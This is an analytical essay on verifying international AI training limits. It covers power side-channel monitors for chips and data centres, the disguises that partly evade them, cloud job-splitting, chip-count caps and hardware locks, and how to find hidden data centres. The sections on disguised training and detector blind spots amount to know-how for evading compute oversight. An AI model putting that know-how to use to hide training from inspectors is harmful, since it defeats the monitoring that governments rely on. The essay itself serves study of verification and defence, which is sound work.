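Inspectors can attach their own sensor instead of relying on the chip's own reports. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including on models it was not trained on. The clearest sign of training came when the chip updated the model's weights. The probe took 10 million readings a second, but accuracy barely changed when the researchers kept only one reading in 256, so a cheaper sensor might be enough.

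Another 680 recordings covered training under four disguises. A classifier trained on three of the disguises detected the fourth at least 99% of the time in three of the four cases. In the hardest case it detected the disguised training between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model, and an extra rule for detecting the weight update raised this to at least 98%.

Hiding also slowed training by 28% to 69%. If the same slowdown applied to the thousand-chip run, it would take 400 to 945 days instead of 290. The actor would have to stay hidden throughout, and the finished model would be more out of date.

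Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe, but the monitor learns what permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so nobody has to guess how a cheat might disguise training. On a test day, it caught all 188 complete episodes of hidden training, the shortest about five seconds long, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

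The monitor learns from recordings of permitted work, so it is unreliable if they are incomplete or corrupted. When Kimpson left a permitted activity out of the recordings, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly whenever the chip did that activity, so inspectors would notice the mistake. Corrupted recordings were worse, because they could make the monitor miss hidden training without raising any alarm. Testing the monitor on known training exposes some of these failures but not all. The experiment used only one chip and a very small model, and the simulated cheat did not adapt to the monitor.

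A large site would need thousands of probes. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that inspectors would also have to be there almost continuously, which a company might tolerate but a rival government probably wouldn't.

### The rhythm of a training run

A single meter where electricity enters the building would be far less intrusive. It can't pick out individual chips, but ordinary large-scale training is still visible in the building's total power draw because the chips all work in step. They compute together for a fraction of a second, drawing a lot of power, then exchange their results, which takes less power, and start again. Each cycle takes about a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such common rhythm, since requests arrive and finish at different times.

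Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model made the data centre's power use swing by tens of megawatts (Scher and Thiergart, 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). Grid operators already treat such swings as an engineering problem.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated what such a meter would record. The rhythm drifts because every chip waits for the slowest one, and a chip may slow down when it overheats or the network is busy. A simple test for one fixed rhythm caught 98% of simulated runs when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a faint signal as its frequency changes.

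With that method, a five-minute recording was enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter can be fairly basic, as long as it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

They also tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 strengths, and the method caught at least 95% of runs in 43 of those cases. The strongest disguise they found hid 73% of the five-minute recordings. When they combined a whole day's recordings, they still caught 87% of the runs that used it, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per day.

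In small-scale experiments, training with that disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality. Training with another disguise needed 267% more, and the method caught every run that used it within six hours. A 93% increase would stretch the thousand-chip run from 290 days to about 560. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, they would offset that increase in about seven months.

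### Why watching for longer may not help

A disguised run that escapes detection one day will probably escape it the next, because its rhythm and the other work around it stay much the same. An 87% chance of catching a run on its first day therefore does not rise to 99.8% over three days, as it would if each day's chance were independent.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 runs with the strongest disguise, each followed for a day. Their test flagged 44% of them within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% by the end of the day. For 25 of the 200, the evidence did not build up over time on average, so the same test would never flag them.

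The sampling formula needs the same caution, because choosing new chips at random doesn't make the detector's mistakes independent. If every chip used for the secret training runs the same disguise, a detector that misses the training on one chip may miss it on all of them. Inspectors would gain more from adding a different kind of check than from repeating the same one.

### A thousand sites and one false alarm a day

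A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per site per day sounds very low. Across 1,000 monitored sites it gives

1,000 × 0.001 = 1 false alarm a day

or 365 a year. If one of those sites started a hidden run during the year and the monitor caught it, inspectors would have one real alarm among 366. Most alarms would be false even though the detector was working as designed, because hidden training is rare and innocent days are common.

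The true false-alarm rate could also be higher. In 2,000 simulated days without a hidden run, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with a rate from 0.05% to 0.44%. At 0.44%, 1,000 sites would produce more than four false alarms a day.

Detectors that judge short recordings one at a time would produce far more false alarms. The table scales up the rates from the experiments, counting every wrong flag as a false alarm.

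| Detector | False alarms in tests | Equivalent per day |
|---|---|---|
| Chip readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | 3.06% of 30-second recordings | 88 per chip |
| Current at the chip (Kimpson) | 1 in 8.8 hours | 2.7 per chip |
| Building's power, each recording alone (Kimpson and colleagues) | 1% of five-minute recordings | 2.9 per site |
| Building's power, a day's recordings combined (Kimpson and colleagues) | 0.1% of days | 0.001 per site |

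These equivalents are rough, because one alarm is very little evidence for a rate and the mistakes in chip readings may come from a few unusual kinds of work. Still, staff at a site with 10,000 chips could not investigate 27,000 alarms a day. A regulator would have to combine evidence over time and across chips, or raise the threshold for an alarm and miss more hidden training. Rahman and Tajdari expect regulators and cloud providers to make this choice differently, since providers don't want to accuse their customers and regulators don't want to miss a training run.

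Investigating one alarm a day across 1,000 sites seems feasible for an international inspectorate, but governments might not accept the visits. A country with 200 of the sites would have about 73 false alarms a year. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree whether to allow three inspections a year or seven.

Most alarms needn't lead to a visit, though. Inspectors could first ask for the site's records or apply a second test. If the second test wrongly flagged 1% of innocent cases, and its errors were independent of the first test's, the 365 false alarms would fall to about four. Chip snapshots like those Shavit proposed might come close to that. Another test based on power would help less, since the same innocent work could set off both.

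### What a power meter can't tell

The building-level results come entirely from simulation. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements, but they had to invent their model of inference and could not check it against a real site, because companies keep detailed records of data centres' power use private. The researchers plan a trial with many real chips and an outside meter. Their results apply only to training in which the chips stay closely in step, not to low-communication training over the internet.

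Other activity can have a rhythm similar to that of training. In the simulations, three detectors flagged a non-AI program with a repeating cycle, a steady pulse of inference requests, and the chip's own power controls as training at least 97% of the time. Such false alarms would recur at the same sites, which would irritate operators but give inspectors a chance to learn the cause. Gravitational-wave researchers deal with a similar problem by keeping a catalogue of the signals their own instruments produce.

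A more serious limitation is that power says little about how much computation took place. Kimpson and colleagues start from a simple relationship:

P = r × F + P₀

P is the power draw, F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy used per operation, and P₀ is the power used for everything else, such as cooling. The meter measures only P. Because r varies widely with the kind of operation, the same reading could come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or from many that each use little.

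They measured these quantities on Nvidia A100 chips and calculated how much hidden work a meter could not rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of the machine's capacity for the kind of operation its owner declared. The figure can exceed 100% because chips perform some kinds of operation faster than others. Under the strictest conditions, in which inspectors could repeat the declared work and observe the chips' settings, it fell to 5.9%.

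Even 5.9% is a lot at a large site. For 10,000 H100s, if the same share applied, it would be

10,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.059 ≈ 5.8 × 10^17 FLOP per second

which is enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 200 days. This is a limit on what the meter can exclude, and nobody has shown that an operator could actually hide that much under those conditions. But it shows that a small percentage of error at a frontier site can be as large as a GPT-4-sized training run.

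This limits how much a power meter could help enforce compute thresholds. If a site is allowed to run only inference, detecting training's power pattern is enough to show a violation. But if a rule applies only above a threshold, inspectors need to know the size of a run, which power readings measure worst. They would have to rely on the developer's records, checked against snapshots or by repeating part of the run.

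### Runs split between cloud providers

A developer might also split a large run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees a job big enough to report. Banks have the same problem with customers who break up a large deposit to avoid a reporting rule. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could detect such split runs if they pooled their records.

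Under one proposal, each provider would flag any job that was large, fast, or sent a lot of data between machines. If the legal threshold was 10^26 FLOP, providers would flag jobs of 10^24 FLOP or more. A regulator would then add up flagged jobs from the same customer that ran one after another, or that ran at the same time and exchanged data. If the total was too large or the combined speed too high, inspectors would investigate.

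Proponents of flagging jobs by their total computation argue mainly that a disguise can only add activity to a job, not reduce the computation that training requires, so a large enough training run will still be detectable. They accept that this would flag many innocent jobs, but think that's tolerable because so few customers can afford frontier training.

The argument is plausible, but Seferis and Fist ran no experiment and give no detection rates. They also assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host a frontier run, that those companies know who their customers are, and that they report large jobs to one another or to a common regulator. Most of that reporting doesn't happen, and the United States never finalised its 2024 proposal to require some of it. A developer who rented under several unconnected names would look like several small customers.

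The method's proponents aim to stretch a hidden frontier run to three years or more, by which time other developers would have moved well ahead. They call this "effectively safe" and don't claim that the method would make secret training impossible. A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over three years needs about 2,700 H100s at 40% of peak speed, so limits set on that basis would not flag the thousand-chip run of 10^25 FLOP, which uses less compute both in total and per second. That gap matters if AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability that such a run could reach.

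Seferis and Fist say their method would fail in one case, when the separate parts of a training run exchange almost no data. When they wrote, the experiments they knew of had trained models of at most about a billion parameters this way, and they doubted that it would work at the frontier. Covenant-72B has since weakened that doubt, but its participants still each sent about two gigabytes every round, at regular intervals that a cloud provider could notice.

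## Caps on how fast anyone can train

A training run that takes years is much less useful to a rogue actor than one that takes months, because inspectors have longer to find it and other developers move ahead in the meantime. Some proposals would therefore limit how fast anyone can train, as well as how much computation may go into a model.

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the text and a commentary. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and either country could veto the coalition's decisions. No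 government has taken up the draft, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

### A treaty with a limit of 16 chips

The draft has four main limits:

| Limit | What it covers | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Training a new model | Ban above the limit |
| 10^23 FLOP | Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Ban above the limit |
| 10^22 FLOP | Any training run | Approval and monitoring above the limit |
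| 16 H100-equivalents | Chips that share a site or a fast network, or work together | Larger clusters only in declared, monitored facilities |

Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show the coalition its code, its data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods from an approved list, and the coalition could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

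The ban would begin at a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation as the draft allows, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times. A run at the limit costs around a million dollars, according to MIRI's post explaining its choice of numbers. Arms-control treaties have used numerical caps before, as in 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

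Further training has a lower limit because many large models are already in circulation. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from running those models, but want to keep anyone from making them much more capable. The limit would not prevent cheap retraining like the $200 job on Llama 2 Chat, which cost far less than the roughly $140,000 needed for a run of 10^23 FLOP at $2 per chip-hour.

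### How a limit on chips becomes a limit on speed

Inspectors can enforce a ban on large training runs only at sites they know about. The 16-chip limit is meant for everywhere else. The time that a run takes is

T = C ÷ (N × r × u)

where C is the total computation, N is the number of chips, r is the peak speed of each chip and u is the share of that peak the chips achieve. A limit on N therefore sets a minimum for T. For 16 H100s at full 16-bit speed:

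16 × 990 × 10^12 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 730 days

Real runs don't reach full speed. At the 40% assumed in earlier examples, the run would take five years. (Scher and colleagues also get two years, but they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed, at 50% of that peak.)

The table gives the time for larger clusters, all at 40% of 16-bit peak speed.

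| H100s | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

MIRI admits that inspectors probably can't reliably find clusters of 16 chips. They may not need to, because someone with so few chips would have to train for years to break the ban. With a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, it would take a month. The limit therefore protects against secret training only if inspectors can find most clusters well above it, and Scher and colleagues expect the search to become quite difficult below about 100 chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that a later simulation showed that the definition of a cluster was too loose, and that the institute added a limit on total memory that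 April.

The 16-chip limit doesn't prevent the case in the last row of the table, because it doesn't restrict declared sites. A government breaking the agreement could take over a site with 100,000 H100s and pass the ban's threshold in seven hours. The 2015 agreement with Iran reduced the number of working centrifuges, but this draft leaves the declared chips in place. Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI models. They rely instead on inspectors noticing the breach and on other governments responding, first with sanctions and, if those fail, with stronger measures to disrupt the project. The coalition could also limit how fast declared chips run, or have them switched off if inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing.

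### Why the limit would have to keep falling

Faster chips don't shorten the five years, because the draft counts computing power in H100-equivalents. If a new chip is four times as fast as an H100, an undeclared cluster can have only four of them instead of sixteen. But computing power gets cheaper. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and if computation per dollar doubles every two years, the same capacity will cost about $125,000 in 2029. More people could then afford a cluster at the limit, and eventually ordinary machines would exceed it. The coalition would have to choose between inspecting those machines and raising the limit.

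Lower-precision arithmetic shortens the run, because a chip can perform about twice as many operations a second if each number has half as many bits. At 40% of their 8-bit peak, 16 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in two and a half years. On chips that can also train with 4-bit numbers, it might take 15 months, if the model still learns properly at that precision. The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so lower precision makes an illegal run finish sooner but doesn't let a developer do more training within the law.

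Better algorithms have a much larger effect. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by 3x a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite. Training that takes 16 H100s five years today would take 20 months with next year's methods and about 10 weeks with the methods available in three years. To give the same protection, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three.

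An actor could exploit this by waiting for better algorithms. Someone who started training now would finish in five years, but someone who waited 18 months would then need less than a year of training and would finish about two and a half years from now.

For this reason Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better training methods, though they call such bans controversial and normally a bad idea. They worry about sudden advances as well as steady ones. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could check on it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce, because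 a researcher needs little space and can test many ideas on a few chips.

### Limits built into the chips

Inspectors would have less to do if chips enforced the limits automatically. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, proposes this in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. Many phones run only approved operating systems, and their owners can lock them remotely if a thief takes them. An AI chip could similarly run only with permission from an outside authority, such as the manufacturer or several governments acting together. Aguirre describes three functions that would limit computing:

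- **Metering.** The authority permits a set amount of computation. The chip counts its operations and stops when it has used up the allowance, unless new permission arrives.
- **Approved connections.** A chip can exchange data only with the chips on a list, which limits the size of a cluster.
- **A speed limit.** A finished model can't run faster than a set rate.

In the formula for training time, metering limits C and the list of connections limits N. Aguirre's speed limit applies to inference, so the list of connections would slow training the most.

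Aguirre suggests starting with caps of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind a model's output and 10^20 FLOP per second on the rate at which it runs. The first cap is a thousand times MIRI's limit for training. Nobody had trained a model with that much computation when Aguirre proposed the cap, whereas MIRI deliberately set its limit below the frontier.

Aguirre writes that the relevant chips already have the hardware that a first version would need. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is much less optimistic after rating 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working:

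| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Inspection visits, and cloud companies cutting off customers | Usable now |
| Limits on cluster size through equipment outside the chip | Near-term |
| Metering on the chip | Needs research and development |
| Off-switches that trip when permission lapses | Need research and development |
| Limits on connections, built into the chip | Speculative |

The two accounts are compatible if a "first version" is for companies that cooperate. An H100 already has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them. They could help an honest company report its computation, but monitoring a rogue developer that keeps the chip in its own building is much harder.

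Space on the chip isn't the obstacle. One design that Ansari describes scatters thousands of tiny circuits across the chip, each of which disables some essential function unless it regularly receives permission. Ten thousand such circuits, with about 40,000 transistors each, would use

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. The difficulty is making circuits that an owner with time and good equipment can't defeat.

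Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the new chips, and another four years before enough of them are in use. Over five and a half years, the low end of that estimate, the computation needed for a given capability would fall about 400-fold if it fell threefold each year. Chips already sold would still lack the new functions, but Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could add some of them within a year or two, once the designs are ready and governments know where the chips are.

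Methods such as DiLoCo also weaken limits on connection speed, because they let groups of chips train together while exchanging very little data. Ansari found no published analysis of what speed cap would prevent frontier training and still allow legitimate scientific computing.

The US government briefly considered a software version of such a cap. In March 2026 Reuters saw a draft export rule under which a foreign buyer of fewer than 1,000 chips could avoid needing a licence, according to The Indian Express's *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*. The seller would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to use software that prevented them from being linked into a larger cluster. If it worked, the software would severely limit training speed, since a single H100 at 40% of its peak would need 80 years to perform 10^24 operations. The government withdrew the draft on 13 March,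 about a week after the report, and gave no reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The withdrawal left it unknown how well the software would have worked on a buyer who wanted to remove it.

### Letting training grow slowly

A milder cap would let the largest training runs keep growing, but at a slower rate. One proposal, modelled on the 2°C target in climate policy, would limit growth to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this means

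10^0.2 ≈ 1.6

or growth of 1.6x a year, compared with about 5x recently. The largest run would take five years to grow tenfold instead of about 17 months.

The proposal starts from 10^24 FLOP in 2022, which gives

limit in year Y = 10^(24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022))

This schedule would not allow a model of GPT-4's size until 2029 or one of Grok 4's size until 2036. Both models already exist, so a government introducing such a limit now would have to start it much higher.

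Critics worry about an "overhang", a growing gap between the largest training run the law allows and the largest the world's chips could support. Anyone who broke the rule could then jump a long way ahead at once. Raising the limit by 1.6x a year partly addresses this. Computation per dollar grows by about 1.4x a year, so the limit would rise faster than chips get cheaper, and developers would still spend roughly 12% more each year on the largest legal run. But some existing data centres could exceed the limit from the first day.

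Algorithms would also keep improving. If they improved 3x a year, the combined gain from more computation and better methods would fall from 15x a year to 4.8x, which is a large slowdown but far from a halt.

A cap on training speed does little to stop a rogue actor directly. A run of 10^25 FLOP would be legal before long and would get cheaper every year. But under a cap, the leading developers would take longer to first reach a dangerous capability, so others would have to wait longer to copy it.

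### Slowing the companies that report

In summer 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support the tools needed for "pacing" AI development. *How to pace the US frontier*, a response from the AI forecasting and policy group AI Futures Project, proposes several ways to do this. One is to require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for serving customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

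Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from other research, since many experiments serve both purposes. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results from the safety share, with some exceptions. A company that secretly used that share to improve its models would then give its competitors the same improvements.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company could account for its compute use. It would log each job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip, the time and the data. It would then sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In their example, the share of compute used to improve capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, a 3.3-fold cut. If the work slowed in proportion, a four-month project would take about 13 months.

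Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If they mean 6% of all the company's computing, this error would be tolerable with a 20% limit on research but would make a 5% limit useless, because a company could double its permitted research within the margin of error.

Another drawback of a fixed share, according to the AI Futures Project, is that it gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The group would rather slow down most at the end, when it expects mistakes to be more dangerous. It also suggests barring companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research, which would slow progress more as AI took over more of the work.

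These schemes apply only to companies that declare their chips, so a rogue developer that nobody has heard of would not be audited. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could cheat under almost any such scheme by doing forbidden work on chips that the auditors can't see. Auditors would therefore have to check the full list of a company's chips as well as how it uses them.

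Slowing the declared companies could also slow a rogue developer. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, since much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. A rogue developer would presumably depend on others at least as much. Lifland wants to slow research as well as training runs, because companies that only delayed their runs would go on accumulating better algorithms, which others could steal and use at once.

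### If a small run is enough

All these caps depend on a guess about how much computation a dangerous model needs, and MIRI says nobody knows the answer. Developers can use small experiments to predict how accurately a larger model will predict text, but not what it will be able to do. Even those predictions assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI calls its limit a gamble, and defends it by comparing the world to a driver in fog who is heading towards a cliff at an unknown distance and ought to brake.

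If it takes 10^27 FLOP to train a dangerous AI, capping clusters at 16 chips is a very safe gamble. A cluster that size would need 5,000 years with present methods, so a much looser cap would also work. If it takes only 10^22 FLOP, 16 chips could finish the training in 18 days.

One reader of MIRI's post thought superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP. A single H100 running at full speed could perform that many in 28 hours, and no government could keep track of every chip that powerful. The reader concluded that a plan shouldn't depend on enforcing a limit that low.

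There is no evidence that so little computation is enough to train a general AI that surpasses people. The figure is plausible for specialised models, since the protein model AlphaFold took about that much. Under the MIRI draft, anyone could train a biological model with that much computation without telling the coalition, and 16 H100s would finish the training in an afternoon. Speed caps are therefore much better suited to preventing a superintelligence that needs an enormous training run than a small model that helps somebody make a pathogen.

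### Who would have to be watched

The strongest political objection to controls on this scale is that they would intrude on everyone. An expert who advised the US government on chip export controls makes this case by comparing chips with uranium. Large amounts of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity, and governments can control the uranium without watching what people do with the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, so a government can't tell whether someone is misusing them without looking at what people run on them.

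The adviser spent months looking for a technical way to identify only the dangerous uses without invading everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. Whoever ran the controls would also have great power over an essential resource, and might use it to make an authoritarian government permanent. The adviser supports some export controls and customer identity checks, but thinks the danger grows as the rules get stricter.

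Scott Alexander answers such objections in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He defends Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. Under Plan A, chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Alexander compares this with the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which burden manufacturers, pharmacies and doctors but haven't turned the country into a police state. He guesses that chip companies would go from about average regulation to the most regulated 5% of industries, and that chips would cost a few percent more.

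He concedes that Plan A would end the training of new open-weight models after 2030 and might require a temporary tax on consumer hardware. But he argues that nobody would need a licence for a laptop, because training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

This is a good answer for rules that affect a few factories and large data centres. It is less convincing for the MIRI draft, which would cover anyone with half a million dollars' worth of chips and have officials question researchers about their work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave that power with one to ten people.

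Alexander's reassurance about laptops also depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve 3x a year, then in three years training a model as capable as today's best would take 0.2% to 0.4% of the world's phones and computers. Plan A could speed this up, because it would make companies publish their research so that no single one gets too far ahead. A rogue developer could read that research too. MIRI's ban on research is meant to keep the amount of hardware needed from falling. If the ban failed, a cap would have to cover ordinary computers to work. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

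## Finding a hidden data centre under a US–China agreement

A government that breaks a limit on AI training has advantages that no other rogue actor has. Its police won't raid the site, its power company can supply the electricity, and it can imprison anyone who reveals the project. It can also sign the agreement first, so that its rival holds back while it builds.

The August 2026 article in War on the Rocks sets out a reference case for such an agreement. The United States and China would each have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers, and accept monitoring of it. Otherwise, the run would be illegal. AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint secretariat would compare those records with lists of chips and ask for access if they didn't match.

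The agreement would warn each country of what the other was building, without capping what either could build. According to the article, both countries would probably want this only if neither believed that a short lead could become permanent.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors have several ways to recognise training inside a declared site, so a cheating government would probably prefer an undeclared one. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for undeclared sites to be the first part of an agreement to fail as violations require less compute.

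New chips are fairly easy to track because chip designers rely on TSMC for processors and can buy the fast memory they need from only three companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a declared site, a hidden stock couldn't grow, and inspectors would only have to search for chips made before the agreement began.

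Those older chips number in the millions. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, and attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI has found the physical location of only 15% of the chips, but it looked only for large sites.

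Even good records leave room for a large hidden site. Suppose a country holds one million H100-equivalents and its records are uncertain by 2%:

1,000,000 × 0.02 = 20,000 chips that could be missing

20,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (7.9 × 10^18) ≈ 1.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 146 days

The missing chips could therefore reach California's threshold in under five months. A run the size of Grok 4's would take them two years. To make a run at California's threshold take three years, inspectors would have to account for all but about 2,700 chips, an error of 0.27%.

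The gap in China's records would be much larger than 2% at first, because smugglers may have supplied about a third of its AI compute. The gap is also only an upper limit on the number of chips a country is hiding. Even an honest country would have a gap, since chips break, owners scrap them, and clerks make mistakes.

### What satellites and electricity records can reveal

Large data centres are visible from space mainly because they have to get rid of heat. A site with 10,000 H100s can fit into about 2,000 square metres, but it gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, usually through cooling towers or large water-cooled machines called chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them looks odd.

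The evidence for this cut-off comes from one study by Joshua Clymer, who tested a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. In his sample, where nobody had tried to disguise the buildings, the program detected every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

The table combines the physical descriptions from Koopmanschap and Barten with the time each site would need for a training run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% of peak speed.

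| H100s at one site | Power draw | Cooling equipment | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts or more | Large arrays of towers or chillers | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 80 years |

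For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the table is fairly encouraging. A site that could pass for a hotel would need eight years to reach it, and by then its model would be badly out of date. Under the lower threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, the same site would need only a month. Low-communication training also weakens the protection, because several small sites could train one model together.

Electricity records help over roughly the same range. Data centres draw a steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites. A 0.1-megawatt data centre would be hard to pick out among millions of ordinary business customers. Inspectors would also need the power company's cooperation, which a cheating government could block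 or fake. A large site might not use the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much.

Aircraft could take sharper pictures than satellites, but a government can close its airspace. Sensors might detect digging for an underground site, but they would not show whether it was for a data centre.

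Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines an extreme case, a seabed site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and concludes that it is technically feasible but only under demanding conditions. The biggest obstacle is maintenance, because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. Such a site would be easiest to detect during construction, because few factories can make the pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions.

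### People who know

A tip can expose a site of any size, and the chance of a tip depends more on how many people know about the project than on how many chips it uses. Scher and Thiergart judge that spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews could all contribute within a year of a decision to use them.

A made-up example shows why large projects are harder to keep quiet. Suppose each person involved has a 0.5% chance of telling an inspector or a foreign government:

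with 500 people: 1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 92%

with 50 people: 1 − 0.995^50 ≈ 22%

A government would pick loyal staff and frighten the rest, so the true chances of someone reporting the site could be far lower. People are also less likely to speak up when others stay silent, and none of the scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plans to create gene-edited babies raised a public alarm.

Inspectors can also find a site of any size through challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to undeclared places, but only if they pick the right address. If a country had 1,000 buildings that might hold the chips, inspectors who visited 20 at random would have a 2% chance of finding the site. They would usually need a tip about where to look, as nuclear inspectors do.

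### Six layers of verification

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose combining six methods, since every method has gaps. They call the methods layers because each could in principle check a whole agreement, so one may catch what another misses. The working paper, which had not yet been formally peer reviewed, draws on interviews with 18 experts and covers AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

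| Layer | How it would work | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log traces of their own work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | Could be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
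| Analog sensors | Meters estimate how much computing took place, and a trusted cluster repeats part of the declared work | Could be added to existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a confidential channel | Ready to set up |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, and other agreements have used them |
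| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Already in use |

Baker and colleagues think the methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but say it is unclear how effective these methods would be. They expect states to be able to get around the hardware until research has advanced substantially. Experts disagree about how long that will take. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, some think chips with built-in verification would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while others think it is impossible to make chips that rival states could rely on.

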